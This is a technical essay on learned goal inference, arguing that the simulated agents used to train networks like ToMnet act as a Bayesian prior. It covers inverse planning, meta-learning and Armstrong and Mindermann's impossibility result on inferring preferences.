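# The simulated agent population as an implicit prior in learned goal inference

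## What a goal-inference network is and what its simulator supplies

A goal-inference network is a neural network that estimates what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. A simple test case is a maze on an 11-by-11 grid, with a few walls and four coloured objects. An agent crosses the maze and steps onto the orange object, which ends the episode. The network receives the layout and the agent's moves. It then receives a new maze, with the same four objects in different places, and must predict which one this agent will walk to. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, set this task for a network they called ToMnet. The name refers to "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others.

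We can't directly observe people's goals, so the training examples come from a simulator. A designer programs artificial agents, gives each one a goal, runs them through mazes and records the runs. These agents are the simulated population, and the network that learns from them is the observer network.

An agent's walk to the orange object has several possible explanations. The agent may have wanted orange. It may have wanted blue but wrongly thought blue was out of reach, or it may have mildly preferred blue but hated walking, and orange was close. To distinguish these explanations, researchers divide the agent into a goal, beliefs and a planner. The goal is what the agent is trying to obtain, which a simulator stores as a target or as a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number). The beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the maze, correctly or not. The planner is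 the rule that turns the goal and beliefs into moves, and it includes every mistake the agent makes along the way. An error style is a particular way of going wrong, such as random slips or a habit of looking only two steps ahead.

The hard part is separating the agent's goal from its planner. Many different desires could explain the same behaviour, which Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls a major bottleneck, and there is a formal proof that behaviour alone cannot determine the split. An observer watching the agent in the maze therefore has to start with assumptions about which explanations are likely. The probabilities it gives to the rival explanations are its prior before the agent moves and its posterior afterwards.

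### Inverse planning

In inverse planning, the older method, the researcher writes out the observer's assumptions in full. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes the method as inferring a goal from a plan, the reverse of producing a plan from a goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) did this by inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) named this assumption the "principle of rationality", under which people expect an agent to plan approximately rationally towards its goals, given its beliefs.

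The calculation is Bayes' rule. For a goal $g$ and a series of moves $a_1, \dots, a_t$ made from positions $s_1, \dots, s_t$,

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior over goals. The other factors give the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would have made each move, and to compute them one needs a planner. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational planner:

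$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\right)}.$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in state $s$ to an agent that wants $g$. In a maze, it can be minus the length of the shortest trip to $g$ that begins with $a$. $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks good moves. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent moves at random, and when $\beta$ is large, it almost always takes a shortest route.

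The inferred probability of each goal depends heavily on $\beta$, as a small example shows. An agent starts in the middle of an open grid, with one object three squares away in each compass direction and a prior of 25% on each. It can move one square north, south, east or west, and it takes two steps north. With $\beta = 1$, the two formulas give a probability of 96% that it wants the northern object. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same two steps give 34%. Because $\beta$ is explicit, a reader who disagrees with the result can dispute the value chosen.

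The form of the Boltzmann rule is also open to argument. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adopts it as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic departures from the best action, but acknowledges that it leaves out other forms of approximate rationality. (NIPE also has an explicit prior, which makes nearer goals more probable at the start.) *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that the rule covers mistakes in single actions, but that an agent can also pursue the wrong goal by mistake, or stop planning too early and commit to a poor plan. It models each kind of mistake with a separate component and compares the full model with versions that each lack one component.

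Inverse planning is still in use. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the Boltzmann rule to the state the agent believes it is in, rather than its true state, and infers goals and beliefs together. This method takes a lot of computation, because in every new maze the observer must work out the value of each move for each candidate goal, and for each candidate belief if it is also inferring beliefs. Amortized inference avoids most of this work at the time of use, because a network is trained once on many examples and then gives an answer in a single pass. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted an observer that could keep up with an agent as it moved, and gave speed as a reason to prefer a network to the classical algorithms.

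### ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues were less concerned with speed than with learning both the models of agents and the method of inference from scratch. They contrasted this approach with earlier work that relied on "hand-crafted models of agents as noisy-rational planners", a fair description of the Boltzmann formula.

In each round of meta-training, the simulator picks an agent, generates some past episodes with it (between zero and ten in one version), and then puts the same agent into a new maze. The observer network receives the past episodes, whatever the agent has already done in the new maze, and a query about what comes next. It has no access to the agent's reward function, parameters or identity. The simulator records what the agent actually did, and training adjusts the network to give that continuation a higher probability. This repeats with new agents in batches of sixteen,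 for two million batches in the goal experiments. Because the agents keep changing, the network cannot succeed by memorising one of them and has to learn to characterise a new agent from a little evidence.

ToMnet has three modules, which correspond to what an observer might know at different times:

- The character net processes each past episode separately, turns it into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The sum, the character embedding, stands for what is stable about this agent.
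- The mental-state net takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding for what can change within an episode. The simplest goal experiments leave it out, because their queries concern the first moment of a new maze.
- The prediction net combines the embeddings with the queried position. It puts out probabilities for the next move, for which object the agent will end up consuming, and for the squares it will occupy later on.

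For the next move, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the network's predicted probability for the move $a_t$ that the agent really made in state $x_t$, and the two $e$ terms are the embeddings. There is no $\beta$ here and no $Q$. The same expression would serve for an agent that ran away from whatever it wanted. Nor did the architecture change, apart from its capacity, when the researchers moved from one kind of agent to another. On that footing Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that ToMnet learns its models while "making few assumptions about the generative processes driving these agents' decision making".

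This is right about the network but not about the agents. In the four-object maze, each agent planned optimally for its own rewards using value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best move from every square. A programmer had put those planners there by hand, and they were more rational than anything the Boltzmann formula describes. Other experiments in the same work used agents that moved at random or had learned to act through trial and error, and nobody wrote a planner for the agents that learned. The paper calls the trained weights a prior over behaviour and the embedding of a particular agent a posterior, but it does not compare that prior with the hand-crafted ones.

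### Predicting actions and reproducing labels

In its basic form, ToMnet only predicts what agents do. None of its outputs is labeled "goal"; the closest is the probability that the agent will consume a given object. Anyone who wants to know more about the agent's goal has to look in the embedding. Such a network doesn't have to distinguish what an agent wants from what it does out of habit, as long as its predictions are correct.

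Other networks train on labels, which are the simulator's records of what an agent wanted or believed. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A designer fixes a list of possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game supplies the true intention at each moment, and the network learns to predict it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on three kinds of label: a simulated pedestrian's destination, its standing preferences among places, and its beliefs about which places are open. The network predicts the destination from the path so far and its own estimates of preference and belief. A researcher can therefore mark a café as closed in the estimated beliefs and see how the predicted destination changes,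 which an action-predicting network does not allow.

Labels of this sort hardly exist outside simulators. Cuzzolin argues that true records of people's mental states are unavailable, and possibly non-existent, in all realistic scenarios, which makes this kind of supervision look artificial. Rabinowitz and colleagues met the same difficulty when extending ToMnet to beliefs. They had to train their agents to report where they believed each object was, and they doubted that the method would scale in its current form because it needs access to the hidden beliefs of others. Doering and colleagues agree that real data lack these labels, but conclude that a claim to infer mental states therefore has to begin in a simulator, where the true states are known.

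Labels also give the designer a second way to influence the network. If the designer changes the simulator's record of what the agents wanted but leaves every simulated move as it was, a network trained only on moves stays the same, but one trained on the labels gives different answers about the same behaviour.

### What the designer specifies

Someone has to make six choices before either kind of training can start. The table shows the choices made for two simulators, the basic four-object maze of 2018 and the pedestrian map of 2026.

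| Choice | Rabinowitz and colleagues | Doering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A reward for each of four objects, nearly all of it on one | One of 24 places, in six categories such as food, study and exercise |
| Beliefs and perception | Full view of the maze, so no false beliefs | An open-or-closed belief about each place; all are in fact open |
| Planners | Value iteration, with random choice between equally good moves | A Boltzmann choice among the shortest routes |
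| Proportions | Every agent optimal, no object favoured overall | 15 training agents; in any episode, none or three to five places believed closed |
| Environments | 11 × 11 grids with random walls and object positions | A static map, one goal per episode |
| Labels or targets | Next move, object consumed, later positions | Destination, preferences, beliefs |

The first three rows fix the support of the simulated population, meaning which goals, beliefs and error styles occur in it. The proportions set how often each occurs. The environments matter because different agents can behave alike in some mazes. For example, if only one object is within reach, every agent that finishes early goes to the same place.

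The planner row is the one that concerns rationality, and Doering and colleagues are unusually frank about this assumption. They criticize inverse planning for needing hand-specified likelihoods that rarely hold outside controlled settings. But they also state that their own method assumes agents are approximately rational and follow a nearly shortest path, and that strongly irrational routing would break the link between intention and behaviour. They describe their network as a "structured amortized inverse" of the process that generates the data, so it still relies on the planner, which it has learned to invert.

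Doering and colleagues also ran a version of inverse planning on the same pedestrians, using a Boltzmann formula for the steps. With half the path visible, the network named the right destination 36.3% of the time and inverse planning 34.8%. With the whole path visible, the network reached 55.6% and inverse planning 93.1%. Doering and colleagues treat inverse planning as an approximate upper limit for this simulator because its formula models the near-shortest routes that the pedestrians take. Its advantage is an artefact of the setting and would shrink if the pedestrians wandered. Both methods rely on the pedestrians' tendency to take near-shortest routes. A person wrote that tendency directly into the inverse-planning observer, whereas the network learned it, imperfectly, from 2,040 training episodes produced by a simulator that a person had written it into.

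The field's descriptions of itself pay little attention to this step. Cuzzolin, who complains that researchers have been "shooting in the dark" for want of a definition, offers what he presents as the first formal one. Machine theory of mind is the problem of learning a mapping

$$f: \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{M}, \qquad m: \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{O},$$

which takes an agent from the set $\mathcal{A}$, in an environment from $\mathcal{E}$, to a model $m$ of that agent. The model in turn takes the environment to a set of "insights", such as the agent's intention, its likely next decision or its emotional state. Eight principles go with the definition. They ask, among other things, for learning that never stops, for active questioning where the evidence is ambiguous and for an honest treatment of uncertainty. None of them says which agents $f$ should learn from. The nearest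 is the principle that an observer without evidence should start by simulating others with its own way of thinking, and that amounts to a prior. Elsewhere Cuzzolin repeats the familiar complaint that Bayesian methods force their users to pick a prior, often arbitrarily. Whoever fills a simulator with agents would seem to be picking one as well.

Training a network on simulated agents may remove the assumption of rationality, or may only move it into the rows of that table. In favor of the first view, a simulator can include many planners at once, even ones too messy to invert by hand, so the observer network need not rely on one formula and one value of $\beta$. In favor of the second, a designer wrote, trained or chose every one of those planners, and a person who has only the finished network cannot read that choice from its weights the way anyone can read $\beta$ from a written formula.

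## How training turns the simulated agents into a prior

A designer who fills a simulator with agents is choosing a prior in the Bayesian sense. If training goes perfectly, the observer network gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with the agents' frequencies in the simulator as the prior. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about how the network works inside.

### From the training loss to Bayes' rule

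For each training example, the simulator draws a goal $g$, beliefs $b$ and a planner $k$ with probability $p(g,b,k)$. This joint distribution is the designer's list of agents and their proportions. The simulator then puts the agent into a maze and records its behaviour $\tau$, which has probability $p(\tau \mid g,b,k)$. The observer network, with weights $\theta$, receives $\tau$ and outputs a probability $q_\theta(g \mid \tau)$ for every possible goal. The label supplies the true goal, and training penalises the network by the log loss, $-\log q_\theta(g \mid \tau)$. The penalty is zero if the network gave the true goal a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

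The expected penalty over all the simulator's draws is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g,b,k} p(g,b,k) \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid g,b,k)\,\bigl[-\log q_\theta(g \mid \tau)\bigr].$$

Neither $b$ nor $k$ appears in the square bracket, because the label records only the goal. Summing over them first leaves the joint probability of a goal and a behaviour:

$$p(g,\tau) = \sum_{b,k} p(g,b,k)\, p(\tau \mid g,b,k).$$

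This joint probability equals $p(\tau)\,p(g \mid \tau)$, so the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\Bigl[ H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tau)\bigr) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about the goal that even a perfect observer would have after seeing $\tau$. Training cannot change it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when, for every behaviour the simulator can produce,

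$$q^*(g \mid \tau) = p(g \mid \tau) = \frac{\sum_{b,k} p(g,b,k)\, p(\tau \mid g,b,k)}{\sum_{g'} \sum_{b,k} p(g',b,k)\, p(\tau \mid g',b,k)}.$$

This is the formula of inverse planning, with a sum over every belief and planner in the population. Both factors come from the simulator. $p(g,b,k)$ gives the proportions the designer chose, and $p(\tau \mid g,b,k)$ describes how the designer's planners behave. The simulator also draws the maze, but the maze's probability cancels as long as it doesn't depend on the agent. The formula therefore includes facts about real agents only if the designer built them into the simulator.

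In a small example, half of the simulated agents want the orange object and half want the blue one. In each new maze, an agent that wants blue has a one-in-five chance of wrongly believing that a wall blocks its way to the blue object. If it believes this, it walks to orange instead. When the observer network sees an agent walk to orange, it should ideally assign a probability of $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)$, or 83%, to orange being the goal. If the designer raises the rate of false belief to four in five, without changing the network's architecture or loss, that probability falls to 56%.

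The argument also applies to networks that predict an agent's next move instead of its goal. The ideal prediction is then an average of all the simulated agents' next moves, weighted by how well each agent explains the behaviour so far.

### ToMnet and agents without goals

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this on a population simple enough that they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. The agents had no rewards or goals. Each one moved up, down, left or right, or stayed put, with fixed probabilities that didn't depend on where it was. The simulator drew each agent's five probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of probabilities that add up to one. The distribution's parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the probabilities are. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a typical agent almost always takes the same action, such as moving left. With $\alpha = 3$, most agents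 use all five actions fairly often.

The researchers sampled 1,000 agents for each value of $\alpha$ and trained a separate network on each such population. The network saw between zero and ten past actions, each from a different maze, and had to predict the agent's first action in a new one. If an agent has taken a particular action $n$ times out of $N$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will take that action next as

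$$\frac{n + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

The prior thus works like $\alpha$ imaginary sightings of each action added to the real ones. The table applies the formula to an agent that keeps repeating one action. The last column is for an observer whose prior gives equal weight to the two populations.

| Identical actions seen | Chance of a repeat, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Chance of a repeat, $\alpha = 3$ | Chance of a repeat, equal mixture |
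|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

One observer can draw a nearly certain conclusion from a single step to the left, while the other can conclude almost nothing. Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted their networks' predictions against the exact posteriors and found that each network approximated the posterior for its own population. They had expected this from earlier results on meta-learning.

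They then tested each network on the other populations, measuring the KL divergence between an agent's true action probabilities and the predicted ones after one observation. Each network predicted best on agents from its own training population. The effect of a mismatch can be calculated from the formula. An observer with the $\alpha = 0.01$ prior assigns a 96% probability to a repeated action, but agents from the $\alpha = 3$ population repeat themselves only 25% of the time. Its average log loss on these agents is 3.50 (in natural logarithms), against 1.60 for an observer with the right prior. When an observer with the $\alpha = 3$ prior predicts agents from the $\alpha = 0.01$ population, its loss is 1.40, against 0.21 with the right prior. The mismatch adds 1.90 in the first case and 1.18 in the second, so in this example wrongly expecting strong habits increases the loss more than failing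 to expect them.

A network trained on both populations together had a harder task, called hierarchical inference, because it had to infer both what kind of agent it was watching and what that agent tended to do. The first action gives no evidence about the agent's population, since both populations start at 20% for every action, so the ideal predicted probability of a repeat is the average of 0.96 and 0.25. If the second action repeats the first, the probability that the agent comes from the rigid population rises from 50% to 79%, and if it differs, that probability falls to 5%. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the jointly trained ToMnet learned to make both inferences, although its input didn't include population labels. An observer network that infers goals has to do something similar when its population mixes several error styles.

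The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn a population's statistics. The simulated agents have only habits, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can distinguish wants from habits.

### Meta-training as approximate Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report co-written by Rabinowitz, gives the general argument behind the experiment. The argument covers any process that first draws a hidden generator, such as a die, a maze or an agent, and then draws a sequence from it. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the generators, weighted by how often the process draws each one. According to the report, a network can find this mixture without calculating it because the training samples already follow the distribution given by Bayes' rule. Among simulated agents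 that have just moved left three times, the share that move left again equals the posterior probability of that move, so the network only has to match the frequencies in its training data.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions. The prediction tasks included ToMnet's random-agent problem, with three actions instead of five and $\alpha = 1$. The trained networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The researchers also learned a mapping between the memory that the networks carry from step to step and the running counts that a Bayesian predictor would keep. In nearly all the tasks, each system could replace the other with little error. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, although the tasks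 were small and the sequences only twenty steps long.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues turned the same idea into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They invent a prior over datasets, sample artificial datasets from it, hide one value in each and train a network to fill it in. They prove that the loss equals the expected KL divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction, plus a constant. For Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth curves that can be solved exactly, the network's output was nearly identical to the exact solution. Where no exact solution exists, the network came closer to the Bayesian prediction than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster. *Learning to Infer* (2026) has a similar result for networks that identify which of several candidate models generated a dataset, a task closer to reproducing a goal label.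 The network's excess loss is again the expected KL divergence, this time from the posterior probabilities of the candidates. Networks other than ToMnet can also learn mixtures. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on a mixture of two, five or ten priors came very close to the exact hierarchical answer.

Müller and colleagues stress that their method only requires the ability to sample from the prior, whereas older approximation methods need a formula for the probability of the data. A simulator can therefore include planners too complicated to invert by hand. But any assumption of rationality in those planners is still present in $p(\tau \mid g,b,k)$, and the proofs that justify the method also show that the network inherits that assumption.

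*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions for a network to learn the Bayesian answer: the network must be expressive enough to represent it, and training must converge fully. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately.

### When the simulated agents are few

Simulators often reuse a fixed set of agents, even though the designer may have a smooth distribution in mind. ToMnet's random-agent networks trained on 40,000 batches of sixteen, so each of the 1,000 agents appeared about 640 times on average. The network with the lowest loss on this set is one whose prior puts all its probability on those 1,000 agents. The difference between this prior and a smooth one hardly matters in this experiment, because 1,000 agents with five actions cover the possible habits densely, but it can matter a great deal with more complex agents.

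Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured the difference. Each hidden generator was a linear function from eight input numbers to one output. A transformer saw up to sixteen noisy examples from one function and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of distinct functions in training from a handful to about a million, and compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian observers. One observer's prior covered only the training functions, while the other's was the full Gaussian distribution from which the researchers had sampled them.

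With up to about 64 training relationships, the network behaved like the first observer, performing very well on relationships it had met and poorly on new ones. As the number grew, it moved towards the second observer. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 relationships, training on more examples of the same relationships fitted the network more closely to them. Above that threshold, it made the network better at new relationships, even though memorising the old ones would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training set. The network did better on new relationships than the derivation above would predict because it did not reach the minimum of its training loss.

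The threshold depended on the details of training. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096. A network with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, also had a lower threshold but performed worse. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold. These numbers don't carry over to simulated agents, but the pedestrian simulator of Doering and colleagues had only fifteen training agents.

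Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study a setting much closer to ToMnet's in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Each generator is an urn with balls of several types, and the network sees a run of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. Such an urn is mathematically equivalent to a random agent with fixed action probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues again found networks moving between two strategies, which they call memorising and generalising, as the number of urns and the length of training changed. They explain the choice as a trade-off. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns, but it is more complex, and training favours simple solutions. At intermediate numbers of urns, the network first learned the general rule and then, with more training, switched to memorising the training urns.

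Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing for the same model. In the language of agents, let there be $D$ agents, each with its own fixed probabilities for $K$ actions, and $N$ training records of $T$ actions each. An ideal learner that does not know the $D$ agents in advance falls short of one that does by about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

per prediction. The network therefore comes to know the individual agents once the number of recorded actions, $NT$, is well above the number of probabilities to learn, roughly $DK$. The general rule comes first if $D$ is large enough, because the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on $D$. That rule is the ToMnet formula with $\alpha = 1$. Trained transformers followed the predicted timing closely. With 64 types of action and only 32 sources, a network's loss on new sources was worse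 than that of a uniform guess. With 8,192 sources, the network matched the general rule on old and new sources alike.

These accounts differ on what happens with longer training. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of their smaller network and saw no shift in the threshold, which they took as a sign of a real change in how the network learns. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that any sufficiently expressive and well-trained network must eventually memorise a finite set of agents, given unlimited data. Either way, generating fresh agents for every example avoids the problem. This is easy if each agent is a planner written in a few lines of code, but much harder if each agent is itself a trained network. One of ToMnet's later experiments used only 120 such trained agents, yet ToMnet's log loss on their next actions was 0.72, against 0.73 on 120 new agents. The small set didn't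 lead to visible memorising in that experiment, though the new agents came from the same training procedure as the old.

The choice of agents can matter as much as their number. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a simplified network generalised after training on only four regression problems in three dimensions, because the researchers chose four spread evenly in all directions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew training problems from one cap of a sphere of possible problems and varied the cap's width. Networks trained on a narrow cap learned a strong prior. They did better than the general-purpose method inside the cap when examples were few, but worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps learned a general solution, and outside the cap they did better than an exact Bayesian observer whose prior covered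 only the cap.

That last result qualifies the claim that the simulated population is the prior, because a trained network's working prior also depends on which solutions its architecture and training make easy to find. In regression this dependence often helps, since the simple solution is also the right one. For human goals the simple solution may be wrong. For example, a network could simply treat every walk as a direct route to what the person wants.

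### Rare and impossible behaviour

In the split form of the loss, $p(\tau)$ multiplies each KL term. A behaviour that the simulator produces once in a million draws has a millionth of the total weight, so training does little to correct the network's errors on it. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in networks of the type that Müller and colleagues introduced. The networks generally recovered the exact answer very well, but some error remained in situations that were rare under the training prior, even in larger networks. Networks trained independently on the same prior disagreed in such cases. This suggests that training several copies of the observer and looking for agents on which they disagree could give a simple warning of unreliable goal inferences.

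Network capacity is another limit. Mikulik and colleagues note that a network must be able to represent every state that the Bayesian solution distinguishes. For the random agents, that means storing five counts. For agents with goals, shifting beliefs and several error styles, it may mean storing a large table of possibilities that haven't been ruled out, and nobody knows how to measure in advance whether a given network can do this.

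If the simulator cannot produce a behaviour at all, $p(\tau)$ is zero and the formula for $q^*$ becomes zero divided by zero. Müller and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to cases in which the exact posterior exists. Every agent in ToMnet's basic four-object maze took an optimal route, so even a person who wanders two squares off course and turns back has done something with probability zero. The network will still output four confident-looking numbers, but the theory does not cover them. A Boltzmann planner avoids the division by zero by giving every path some chance, but only by treating every detour as a random slip. *Position* (2025), which argues in favour of such networks, concedes that they can be poor even on data that the prior covers, and that researchers do not yet understand when or why.

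### Proportions, support and labels

Observing an agent more can correct some of the designer's choices but not others. The agents that want orange or blue illustrate the differences, again assuming that an agent has a one-in-five chance of a false belief in each maze, independent of the other mazes.

The proportions are the easiest to correct. Suppose 50% of agents want orange in one simulator and 5% in another. After seeing an agent walk to orange once, the ideal networks assign probabilities of 83% and 21% that it wants orange. After three such walks in three mazes, the probabilities are 99% and 87%, and after five both are above 99%. Ortega and colleagues cite a general bound for predictions: however long the sequence, the Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor given the true generator by at most $\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the generator's share of the prior. For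 a kind of agent that makes up one in a thousand of the population, the total excess is at most 6.9 nats. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a related robustness result for cases where each environment's frequency in use is at most a fixed multiple of its frequency in training.

This correction works only if the network can use the extra evidence and the rival explanations predict different behaviour. The first condition can fail, since the networks in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) performed worse on sequences longer than those in their training. On the second, Ortega and colleagues point out that the mixture's predictions converge on the truth, but the posterior over generators, in general, need not. An observer can therefore become very good at predicting where an agent will go next without working out what it wants. For instance, if a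 designer adds agents that simply walk to the nearest object, every short walk becomes weaker evidence of what an agent wants, and only mazes in which the wanted object is far away will make up for this.

Leaving a goal out of the prior's support is much worse. If no simulated agent wants orange, the prior share is zero, the bound becomes infinite, and the ideal probability of orange stays at zero even after twenty walks to orange. The ideal network instead infers that the agent wants blue and has held the same false belief twenty times in a row. *Position* makes the general point that when the prior excludes the true explanation, exact Bayesian inference settles on the nearest explanation the prior contains. The regression results suggest that a real network may do better, but the missing cases in those problems resembled the training cases, so a designer has no guarantee of this.

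No amount of observation can remove the influence of the simulator's goal labels. Suppose that 50 of every 100 simulated agents walk to orange in every maze. The simulator records 40 of them as wanting orange and the other ten as wanting blue but having a compulsion towards orange. The two groups behave identically, so however many walks are observed, the ideal network assigns an 80% probability to orange being the goal, because 40 of these 50 agents are labelled that way. This is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from a planner. Relabelling the other ten as wanting orange would raise the probability to 100%.

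## Deciding which part of behaviour to label as a want

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from a planner. The paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

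Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, the rule that fixes what the agent does in every state. No real observer could know this much, and further watching would add nothing. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

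The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial, but it means that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward, even from a complete record of behaviour.

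Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of an agent's rewards changes neither which action is best nor the agent's order of preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. An optimal agent's behaviour in a single maze may fit several quite different reward functions, but an observer can rule most of them out by watching the agent in other mazes. If the planner is unknown, more mazes may not help, because the agent may err differently in each one.

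The ambiguity is costly for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. The reason becomes clear if one compares a reward function $R$ with its negative. Write $V_R^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under $R$, and $V_R^{\max}$ and $V_R^{\min}$ for the best and worst values that any policy achieves. Then

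$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = (V_R^{\max} - V_R^\pi) + (V_R^\pi - V_R^{\min}) = V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\min}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under $R$, and it doesn't depend on what the assistant does. One of the two regrets on the left must therefore be at least half of it. So an assistant that can't tell whether someone wants a thing or its exact opposite risks at least that much regret, whatever it does.

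### Whether simplicity picks out the true goal

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this one does not. They start with three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever and that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

| Pair | What the agent wants | How the agent plans |
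|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing, since every action is worth zero | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward |
| Greedy, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do, in each state, exactly what it does (worth 1, against 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To avoid doing what it does (worth −1, against 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

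On the indifferent account, the agent walking to orange has no preference about what it does. On the greedy account, it likes each step for its own sake. On both accounts, it never makes a mistake. On the anti-greedy account, it dislikes every step it takes, so every step is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair produces the policy if one runs the planner on the reward, which adds a few lines to the program. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the true one,

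$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those few lines. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest explanation available. This depends somewhat on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair. The result covers only languages in which the extra steps are short.

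The same reasoning applies to the negative of a true goal. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, which is $\pi$ again. The two minus signs add very little complexity, so a person's real wants and their exact opposite are almost equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, an account of human wants has to specify in intricate detail how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person, so a particular division seems to need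 information that the policy doesn't contain. Third, after thousands of years of interest in human rationality, nobody has found a simple recipe for getting from behaviour to wants.

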